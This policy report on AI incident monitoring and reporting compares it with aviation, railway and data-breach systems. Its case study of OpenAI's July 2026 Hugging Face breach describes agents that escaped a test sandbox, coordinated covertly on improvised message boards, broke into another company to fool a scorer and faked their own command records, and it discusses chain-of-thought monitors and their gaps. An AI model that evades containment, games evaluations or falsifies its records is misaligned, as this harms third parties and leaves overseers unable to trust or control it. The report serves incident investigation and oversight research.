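Once a reviewer confirms an alert, an investigator has to reconstruct what happened, perhaps weeks later and after two updates to the chatbot. The investigator needs the conversation, the records of permissions and approvals, the version of the model that was running, and the standing instructions the pharmacy had given it. The investigator also needs to know whether the chatbot looked up the dosing table or did the arithmetic itself. Judging the scale of the harm requires knowing how many people received the same answer and how long the fault lasted.

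Records are harder to keep for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps and may hand work to one another. Sidhu and colleagues warn that agents' memory systems may not preserve enough information to trace a decision back to its origin.

Every item in such a log also makes it more sensitive. For example, a dosing question may contain a child's age, weight and illness. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies either get users' informed consent or anonymise the data rigorously, and document where the data go and how long they keep them. They accept that collecting less data can leave investigators without the detail they need, and that attackers have recovered personal information from supposedly anonymised data. Storage time involves the same trade-off. A pharmacy that deletes conversations after 30 days protects its customers from a later leak, but cannot investigate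 a complaint that arrives on day 40.

### Studying use without reading conversations

Developers have built tools that try to avoid this conflict by reporting only on groups of conversations. The best documented is Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes how it works. A language model notes selected attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar conversations and discards groups below a minimum size, for example 50. A larger model then writes a short summary of each remaining group, and another model checks the summaries for personal information.

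In spring 2026, three outside research groups each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. One of the studies, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), sorted 249,834 conversations by 17 attributes, including the task's stakes and where the user ran into difficulties. According to Anthropic (2026), the study's Stanford University researchers found that over half the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo.

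The pharmacy's developer could use that information to learn how many people ask about medicines, which is a measure of exposure. The tool is much less suited to finding rare failures. Even if all 250,000 conversations in the sample were dosing questions, an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce two or three wrong doses, too few to reach the summary stage.

The privacy protection also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic reports that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that nobody can check them because nobody is allowed to read the original conversations. The outside researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results for Claude's users, who use it for different kinds of tasks.

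The privacy protection is also incomplete. Annamalai and colleagues ran a copy of the system on invented medical conversations. They found that an outsider who planted their own conversations could make the summaries reveal another person's illness in up to 65% of cases. They did not attack the live system, where an attacker might have to plant millions of conversations. Imperial College London, in an audit that Anthropic arranged for the pilot, failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider this kind of attacker, and that only a mathematical guarantee of privacy would be enough.

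### Threat reports

Investigators of deliberate misuse examine what particular accounts have done, and the laboratories publish some of their findings. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the staff who enforce its rules, intelligence partners and public information. The team bans the accounts involved and feeds its findings back to improve the classifiers.

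Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group used Claude at every stage of its break-ins, including to rewrite its malware whenever security products recognised it. The investigators identified more than 20 target organisations. In another, criminals stole keys that gave access to AI models and used one of them for about three weeks to attack further organisations. Stolen keys make detection harder because the traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer.

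An AI developer sees only the part of an operation that runs through its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. But *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that much of the centre's published work appeared to be original research by local staff, who seem not to have known whom they worked for. ChatGPT's logs would not contain that work. OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that such groups seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use several AI models.

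Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its threat reports, so they cannot show how common misuse is. It also analysed a larger set of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this set includes only the accounts it caught and may miss the most skilful attackers. The threat reports cover misuse by spies but leave out ordinary errors, so engineers at other companies cannot learn from them how often chatbots make mistakes such as misplacing a decimal point.

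### Who can see what

Regulations and standards usually make developers and deployers responsible for monitoring, but each can monitor only the data it has. For example, a software firm might build a pharmacy's chatbot on a model rented through a cloud provider. The cloud provider can see traffic and error rates, the software firm knows the chatbot's instructions and dosing table, and the model's developer knows how it trained the model.

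Privacy commitments to business customers further limit what developers can see. Anthropic included no data from its Team, Enterprise or API customers in the 2026 pilot. An API lets other companies build a model into their own products, so a pharmacy chatbot built on Claude through the API would not have appeared in any of the three studies.

Few developers say publicly how they would trace a harm back through such a chain. Sidhu and colleagues found an explicit method in only two of the 11 frameworks, Microsoft's and NVIDIA's. Microsoft offers monitoring tools to customers who build on its platform. The customer then holds the data, so Microsoft's engineers may learn of a fault only if the customer tells them. NVIDIA's framework describes watermarks, hidden marks that let others identify where a model's output came from. A watermark could link a fake video to a model, but it would not alert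 anyone to a wrong dose.

The developer of an open-weight model does not even have the logs, and may not know that the pharmacy uses the model. The pharmacy can still run its own monitors, but the developer has to rely on users, researchers and the press, so it hears mainly about failures that somebody has recognised and reported.

Wei and Heim conclude from other industries that when knowledge of incidents is spread across different people, reports should come from several kinds of people. They cite a study of an emergency department in which staff reported most of the new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers reported some that staff had not. This variety matters even more for near misses, because a pharmacist who stops a parent from giving the wrong dose may be the only professional who knows about it. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for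 collecting reports of near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely.

Information can also get lost within a single company, as it did at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

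## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: warnings that did not reach the right people

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and it had left out some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full ability. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

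OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour three times in the preceding seven weeks. Even so, the company did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A warning can be lost because nobody notices it (a failure of detection), because the people who notice it misjudge what it means (interpretation), or because they don't tell the people who could act on it (escalation). OpenAI had all three failures, on different dates.

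| Date in 2026 | Event | Who at OpenAI knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use an improvised message board and reach the internet against the rules | An internal team |
| 27 June | A security tool reports scanning inside the research network | On-call responders |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload a shared server, and OpenAI opens a security incident | Responders and the leaders in charge of them |
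| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations | Whoever approved the restart |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party | Staff who learned of the disclosure |
| 19 July | A security tool reports odd activity on OpenAI's own systems | Responders |
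| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face | Responders, then executives |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Everyone |

### What staff knew before the breach

Agents had made the message board by leaving notes for one another on a server meant to supply them with software. The first note, on 12 May, asked other agents for a file that one of them needed for its task. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents on the internet when they should not have been. People had therefore detected the problem, but OpenAI has not said which team this was, how it interpreted what it saw or whom it told. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, OpenAI writes only that the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the board.

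Also on 26 May, agents in another run used strangers' exposed login tokens to write to Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no link between this incident and the July breach, and does not say whether anyone noticed it at the time. It was still a precursor, because agents had acted on Hugging Face's platform without permission.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool reported scanning on the research network. The on-call responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to move through the network, but advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The most likely reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan and probe, so the alert looked like normal test activity. This was mainly a failure of interpretation, because the responders had most of the facts, though they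 also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before.

Late on 4 July the agents used the server so heavily that it went down. This time the responders found an unauthorised user and signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They treated the event as a compromised server: they took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw, told the software's maker and switched to a rebuilt server. OpenAI writes that neither the existence of the message board nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent" to the leaders responsible, yet on-call responders had identified the board only eight days earlier. Information about the board had therefore not been passed on within incident response, or from the team that saw it in May.

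Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, but nobody had changed the models. The research model behind most of the later attack had been trained while it could reach the message board and the internet, and OpenAI's later review found that the training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt server, and by that afternoon they were leaving each other messages again.

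### Eleven days without an alert

OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July, so for the breach itself the failure was in detection. The company already had software that scans a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. That software covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that staff used, but it did not run on these evaluations.

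Hugging Face noticed the attack and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. When it disclosed the breach three days later, it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

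The alert of 19 July came from a different part of the agents' activity. By then they had broken further into OpenAI's own systems, where a security tool detected unusual requests. Responders saw no connection to Hugging Face at first. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them in response to the breach, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation. OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which cites OpenAI's talk at a security conference. Each company held evidence the other needed, and a routine request to cancel credentials led them to share it. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after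 13 July, there might have been no alert to prompt that request.

No agent warned a human either. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, searched about 1,300 agent transcripts for attempts to do so and found none, though between three and six agents briefly considered it. Some agents declined to take part, and one called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" in its reasoning, but no monitor was reading the logs that recorded these refusals.

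### Would the missing monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running at the time, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day's warning would have been useful because the agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after running their first command on a Hugging Face server.

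OpenAI's claim is believable because the agents' reasoning was so explicit. One wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". A monitor could flag that sentence without any information about what happened later. But the claim concerns OpenAI's current system, which the company revised and expanded after the incident. For its retrospective reviews, the company also tuned its monitors to recognise the behaviour its investigation had uncovered, and it does not say whether the monitors now in use share that tuning. If they do, the result shows that they can detect this incident, but it is weaker evidence that they would detect a future one.

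OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate either. The rate would hardly have mattered in the week of the breach, when about 1,200 agents were using the message board and a monitor would have had plenty of real cases to find. In ordinary weeks, when real cases are rare, even a low rate could cause alert fatigue. Staff might then treat a real page the way the responders treated the alert of 27 June, and even a page that came a day early would not help if the person who received it did not stop the run.

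Judgements of the staff need the same caution. People who know how events turned out tend to overrate how predictable the outcome was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A timeline of the breach makes this worse because it contains only the warnings that came before a disaster. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its responders investigated and rightly closed that year. If there were hundreds, the decision of 27 June was ordinary triage that went wrong once, but it looks careless if there were only a few.

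Some of these failures are harder than others to excuse as clear only in hindsight, though. The 27 June decision is the easiest to excuse, since it depended on what scanning means in a hacking test. The failure to tell the security team about the May observation is the hardest. Agents had got onto the internet in breach of OpenAI's own restriction, and anyone could see that without knowing what would happen in July. An email would have been enough to tell the team. It might not have prevented the breach, because the leaders might still have repaired the server and restarted the tests. But they would have made that decision knowing that agents had been communicating and getting out for at least six weeks.

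OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day it writes that they "should have".

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing safety incident plan. The main changes it announced in August address the failures fairly directly.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
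| No monitor on the evaluations | Chain-of-thought monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools |
| Staff misjudged the behaviour | A severity scale that lists what staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting round another company's security |
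| Warnings stayed with those who saw them | Automatic notice to security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes, and a list of teams that must join the response |
| Unclear authority to stop a run | Rules on who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart |
| Slow shutdown | Tools, still in development, to halt a given evaluation or type of agent across the whole company |

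The system pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, responders can act on a warning they do not yet understand.

The events of 19 July give some idea of how much this could help. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, according to the technical report, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. A pause at 12:33, half an hour after the alert, would have come before the agents read the secrets, if staff had known which runs to pause.

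The rule still depends on judgement, because it covers only alerts that the system or its designers have graded as severe. An alert like the one in June might get a low grade for the same reason that the responders let the run continue. Pauses also delay researchers' work, and if most are unnecessary, there will be pressure to narrow the definition of "severe". OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement. That would remove the delay, but the decision to shut down would depend entirely on the monitor's accuracy.

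### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, to look at how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board and about 700 that joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues explain the attack differently from OpenAI's technical report, which describes an attempt to find or steal the answers to the test. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting the new board. The agents had also read the published description of ExploitGym, and their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. They went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no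 such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The difference matters for corrective action because hiding the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

The investigation produced much less evidence about what OpenAI knew beforehand. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May, but this does not show when the researchers became aware of it. The only transcript the investigators saw from before the server was rebuilt is dated 26 June, and it shows an agent coming across the board on the day that agents first gained administrator access. OpenAI had limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the May observation and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope.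 As a result, no outside investigator has published an examination of why the warnings went no further.

In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators had, agents had faked parts of the record of their own commands. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to find. Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

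Jackson and Ford (2026) object in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that a company with a great deal at stake chose its investigators and decided what they could see. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, although Wijk and colleagues state that a note marks any cut that was important to their conclusions. The investigators took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings. In OpenAI's favour, it invited them back twice and gave them more data after they said that their first set was incomplete. The early transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and the final set covered over 90%.

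### Questions that remain open

In *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, Bailey (2026) asked in July which company had detected the intrusion first and when OpenAI knew. The August report shows that Hugging Face detected it several days before OpenAI did.

Most of the remaining questions are about people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. Without it, nobody outside can tell whether the May team reported what it saw and was ignored, or did not think it worth reporting. The first would call for managers who respond to reports, and the second for clearer rules on what to report. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, want the US Congress to ask whether OpenAI had rules for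 escalating such events and followed them. They also want it to ask how often OpenAI's models try to get round containment during tests, which would show how unusual the early warnings were. The question applies to other companies too, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into real systems during testing.

Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, but Wijk and colleagues report that the company told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

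OpenAI made its account public voluntarily, and Covino and colleagues think state AI laws probably did not require a report. Investigators with legal powers may learn more. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Those documents could show what the team wrote down in May and who read it.

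## How reporting systems are designed, and what other industries learned

OpenAI's new escalation rules apply inside one company. An industry-wide reporting system depends on people being willing to tell outsiders about failures, often including their own mistakes. Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. They use seven design choices to describe a reporting system. The table applies these to two very different systems: NASA's system for aviation staff, and the laws in some US states that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer.

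| Design choice | Options | Aviation staff to NASA | Data breaches to an attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies or outsiders, to a company, regulator or other body | Individuals, to an agency that does not regulate them | Companies, to an official who can investigate them |
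| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Security |
| How far the risk materialised | From a defect in the system to actual harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Breaches that have happened |
| Compulsion | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Open |
| What follows | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Warnings, a newsletter and a public database | Possible investigation and claims for damages |

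In a confidential system, the operator knows who sent a report but keeps the name secret, while in an anonymous system only the reporter knows. Anonymity protects reporters more, but the operator cannot call them to ask what happened next.

The choice of recipient matters because people tend to report to whoever is closest. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If parents behave the same way, a government hotline will miss most complaints about the pharmacy chatbot unless the pharmacy passes them on.

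### Why learning and accountability pull apart

Suppose an engineer at the chatbot's developer realises that her code change caused the wrong doses. If her report goes to a regulator who can fine the company, she and her managers have a reason to keep quiet. If the regulator promises not to punish anyone, she is more likely to report, but the families of the sick children may feel that the company has escaped responsibility.

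A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. A system built for learning works best when reports are voluntary, reporters' names are protected and the recipient can't punish anyone. A system built for accountability needs reports that name companies, a legal duty to report and an authority with enforcement powers. Wei and Heim find that systems with both goals are rare, and suggest that governments wanting both build separate systems. They add that regulators may avoid asking for reports if a long list of failures would make the regulators look bad.

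Separate systems still need a rule for events that belong in both. The aviation system's rule is to give no immunity for accidents or crimes.

### How NASA handles a pilot's report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

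The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted to collect safety reports. It recognised that its power to punish would make people less likely to trust the system, as the pilots' association AOPA recounts in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which has no authority over pilots or airlines, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

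NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, who file online or by post. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and the staff combine reports about the same event. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details. NASA returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name and address as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. It then destroys the original report, so it has no name to give to the FAA or anyone else. Reports that the analysts select for closer study go into a public database without identifying details.

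The strip also gives the reporter some legal protection. If the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided that:

- the violation was unintentional;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot filed the report within ten days of the event, or of learning about it.

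The FAA can still record the violation. The pilot avoids the penalty but not the finding.

If a report describes a hazard that should be fixed, NASA warns whoever has the authority to fix it. It sends alert bulletins for urgent cases and "For Your Information" notices for others, and raises some cases in a monthly call with the FAA. NASA can't order anyone to act. In 2023 it passed on a report about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standard, but agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

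By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 warnings, about one for every 280 reports. NASA says the system also contributed considerably to a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit during critical stages of flight. NASA acknowledges that no one can know how many crashes the system has prevented.

### Why most railroads stayed out

In 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US railway regulator, started a similar programme called the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). NASA has handled its reports since 2010. By August 2022 only 23 of nearly 800 US railroads had joined, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Those railroads employed about 23% of eligible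 workers. None of the seven largest freight companies, known as Class I railroads, took part.

The main difference is who has to agree. Any pilot can send NASA a form without asking the airline, and the FAA could offer immunity on its own because the penalties were its own. A train driver can use C3RS only if the railroad, the unions concerned and the FRA have signed an agreement. The FRA needs the railroad's consent because the railroad has to give up its right to discipline staff for the mistakes they report.

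GAO interviewed 14 railroads outside the programme. Ten said they already had their own reporting systems, and six had concerns about the limits on discipline, in some cases because employees might report a mistake just to escape punishment. Five thought the reports would arrive too late, because NASA holds them for at least 30 days to protect the reporter's identity. Five doubted that the system was confidential. A team from management, the unions and the FRA reviews each railroad's reports, and the FRA member is usually an inspector. One Class I railroad worried that what its team discussed would affect its inspections. The FRA and NASA say they know of no breach of confidentiality.

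Small railroads also had so few employees and incidents that colleagues could guess who had written a report. One small railroad that joined in 2019 had received only one report by the time of GAO's study. Many reports, including one that read in full "I was speeding," also had too little detail to be useful.

The airlines' Aviation Safety Action Program also requires company consent, so that requirement doesn't explain everything. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, told GAO that the FRA should offer railroads better incentives to join, as the FAA had done for airlines.

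Seven of the eight participating railroads that GAO interviewed said C3RS had revealed safety problems they had not known about. At one freight railroad, reports showed that trains were breaking a temporary speed limit without management's knowledge, and the company took steps to prevent the speeding.

Political pressure has increased participation only slightly. All seven Class I railroads pledged to join after the transport secretary wrote to them in February 2023, according to FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*. In August 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* listed 21 participants, and the only Class I freight railroad among them was Norfolk Southern, with a pilot program. A bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would force all Class I railroads and Amtrak to take part for two years, according to *AAR Gives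 Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*. Such a law couldn't make train drivers trust the system enough to write useful reports.

### Near misses in hospitals, and what a falling count means

Reporting systems that collect near misses have far more incidents to learn from than those that record only harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

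These figures show that near misses are common, but not that studying them prevents deaths. Wei and Heim also state that reducing near misses can reduce harmful events, citing a 1999 study by Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke. Whether it does depends on whether the two have the same causes. Correcting the chatbot's decimal error would prevent both the near misses and the poisonings it causes. But if the chatbot also, very rarely, fails to warn about a deadly combination of medicines, that correction would sharply reduce the count of near misses and leave the most dangerous fault in place. A simple count of nuclear precursors can likewise hide where most of the risk lies.

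A fall in *reports* is even harder to interpret, because the reporting rate may have fallen instead. Reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which collects them from US charter operators, fell 30% from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. There could have been 30% fewer near misses, or people could equally have gone from reporting, say, 50% of near misses to reporting 35%, while flying became no safer. The foundation listed seasonal effects, better safety and lower participation as possible reasons. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, thought lower participation might be more likely, because reports through other channels, including NASA's, had stayed high. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation called the year's decline encouraging but said it would check for "Reporting Fatigue".

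GAO notes that one railroad that left C3RS, a confidential system for reporting close calls on US railroads, complained that the number of close calls did not seem to be falling. If the count came from employees' reports, a steady or rising number might have meant that staff had begun to trust the system.

Near-miss reports are therefore better for finding causes than for measuring safety. A company that rewards managers for having fewer reports will probably get fewer, whether or not the danger decreases.

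### What compulsory reporting achieved for data breaches

Some of the best evidence on compulsory reporting comes from data breach notification laws. All 50 US states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal information, but the states adopted their laws at different times and the details vary. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used these differences to estimate the effect of each rule.

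Kesari compared states that adopted a rule with a weighted mix of states without it, choosing the weights so that past rates of reported identity theft matched as closely as possible. Kesari then estimated the rule's impact from the gap in those rates that opened after it took effect. The reports came from a federal database of consumer complaints.

| Rule | Average change in identity theft reports |
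|---|---|
| Tell the people affected (the basic law) | −5.6% |
| Also tell the attorney general or a similar regulator | −9.6% |
| Also tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Give notice within a fixed time | −9.3% |
| Report stolen encrypted data if the thief can also decrypt it | −11.5% |
| Let consumers sue | −3.4% |
| Report even breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

Wei and Heim give slightly larger figures for the same research: 10.1% for notifying attorneys general and 13.1% for the encryption rule.

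The encryption rule closed a loophole in state laws. Most of these laws exempted encrypted data from reporting because a thief can't read it without the key, but many didn't mention cases where the thief also took the key. A company then didn't have to report the breach, even though the thief could read the data. An AI law that exempted any output a human had reviewed could fail in the same way if the reviewer had approved answers without reading them.

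The last row of the table suggests that more reporting isn't always better. Kesari calls the result counter-intuitive. Extra notices may have prompted more people to complain without any rise in actual theft, though he finds little evidence of this.

These estimates are uncertain because the data cover only about 20 years, victims report only a fraction of identity theft, and the effects varied between states. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti had earlier estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft* that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by 5.7%, close to Kesari's figure for the basic law. But Greenwood and Vaaler found no decrease in the number or size of breaches in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*

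Both findings could be true. If breaches continue but fewer lead to reported identity theft, notification may work mainly by helping people limit the damage, for instance by freezing their credit. Wei and Heim suggest that reporting to attorneys general may have deterred unsafe practices, but Kesari's results fit damage limitation better, since rules that help consumers protect themselves had larger effects than the right to sue. For AI, this would mean that a report is most useful when it reaches someone who can still prevent harm, such as a pharmacist who can phone the other parents.

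### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary reporting system will transfer easily to AI. Airlines share a strong interest in the public's trust in flying, whereas AI developers compete closely and have been reluctant to disclose details of their models and training data. Other companies may need those details to learn from a failure.

Another difficulty is that the AI industry has almost no unions. Unions help run the airlines' Aviation Safety Action Program and sign the railway agreements. Without a union, an engineer who wants protection has to rely on the employer's promise or on the law.

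AI harms also cross the boundaries between industries. Aviation authorities handle plane crashes, but a single language model may misstate a drug dose, give bad legal advice and help a criminal write malware. Pesticides are a closer match than aviation, because they harm farm workers, consumers and wildlife in different places. Doctors, poison control centres, laboratories, state governments and several federal agencies all collect or exchange reports about pesticides.

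Fear of liability is common to all these industries. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that expect a lawsuit may also keep fewer records, which leaves less to report. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compared 11 US reporting systems in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) and found that four shield at least some reporters from civil liability. The AI Incident Database offers no formal protection.

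Full immunity for AI companies would be hard to justify to the people they harm. Aviation's narrower rule seems a better model. A law could protect reports of near misses and honest mistakes but leave victims free to sue over injuries.

Confidentiality may be the hardest condition to meet. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so removing the company's name from a report may not hide its source. For example, anyone in the field could have guessed the source of an unsigned account of 1,200 agents taking a hacking test. Frontier developers, though large, are in the same position as the small railroads. There are far more pharmacies, hospitals and other deployers, so a confidential system could work better for them.

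### Proposals for AI and the objections to them

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a hybrid system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Companies would have to report certain incidents, other organisations and professionals could report voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have their own channel. One authority would set minimum requirements that agencies could adapt to their own sectors. CSET argues that each kind of reporting has gaps when used alone. In healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

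One objection is the cost to companies and to the agencies that would have to read the reports. In US cybersecurity, for example, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad criteria would swamp an agency with minor cases, so they would limit compulsory reports at first to narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest to voluntary reporting. They would also use existing systems where possible, sending failures in medical devices to the drug regulator and failures in aviation to ASRS. That saves money, but two agencies might then each receive one report of the same flaw in the same model and never connect them. The proposal therefore depends on agencies cross-referencing their reports, which Gailmard and colleagues also recommend.

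In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane suggests that the UK start smaller. The government would first report incidents in its own use of AI, such as wrongly stopped benefits, while it works out which other incidents its regulators miss. This doesn't require AI companies to cooperate, but without their cooperation it would reveal little about failures inside them.

CSET also wants an independent agency to investigate major AI incidents. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but can't make rules or impose fines. Wei and Heim write that this has made companies more willing to cooperate, partly because those that take part gain access to information about the accident. The strongest argument for such an agency in AI is the Hugging Face breach. The agency could have asked why the early warnings went no further, which the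 investigators OpenAI invited could not.

The main objection to a permanent board for investigating AI failures is that others can ignore its advice. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) told Congress that a bill drafted after the fatal 2025 midair collision near Washington would leave many of the agency's recommendations undone, including one to require collision-warning technology. Giving an AI board power to enforce its findings would solve that problem but make companies more guarded with its investigators. A middle course would be to require regulators to answer each recommendation publicly. There are also no agreed methods for investigating AI failures, but a permanent board would be a sensible place to develop them, since its staff would see more than one company's incidents.

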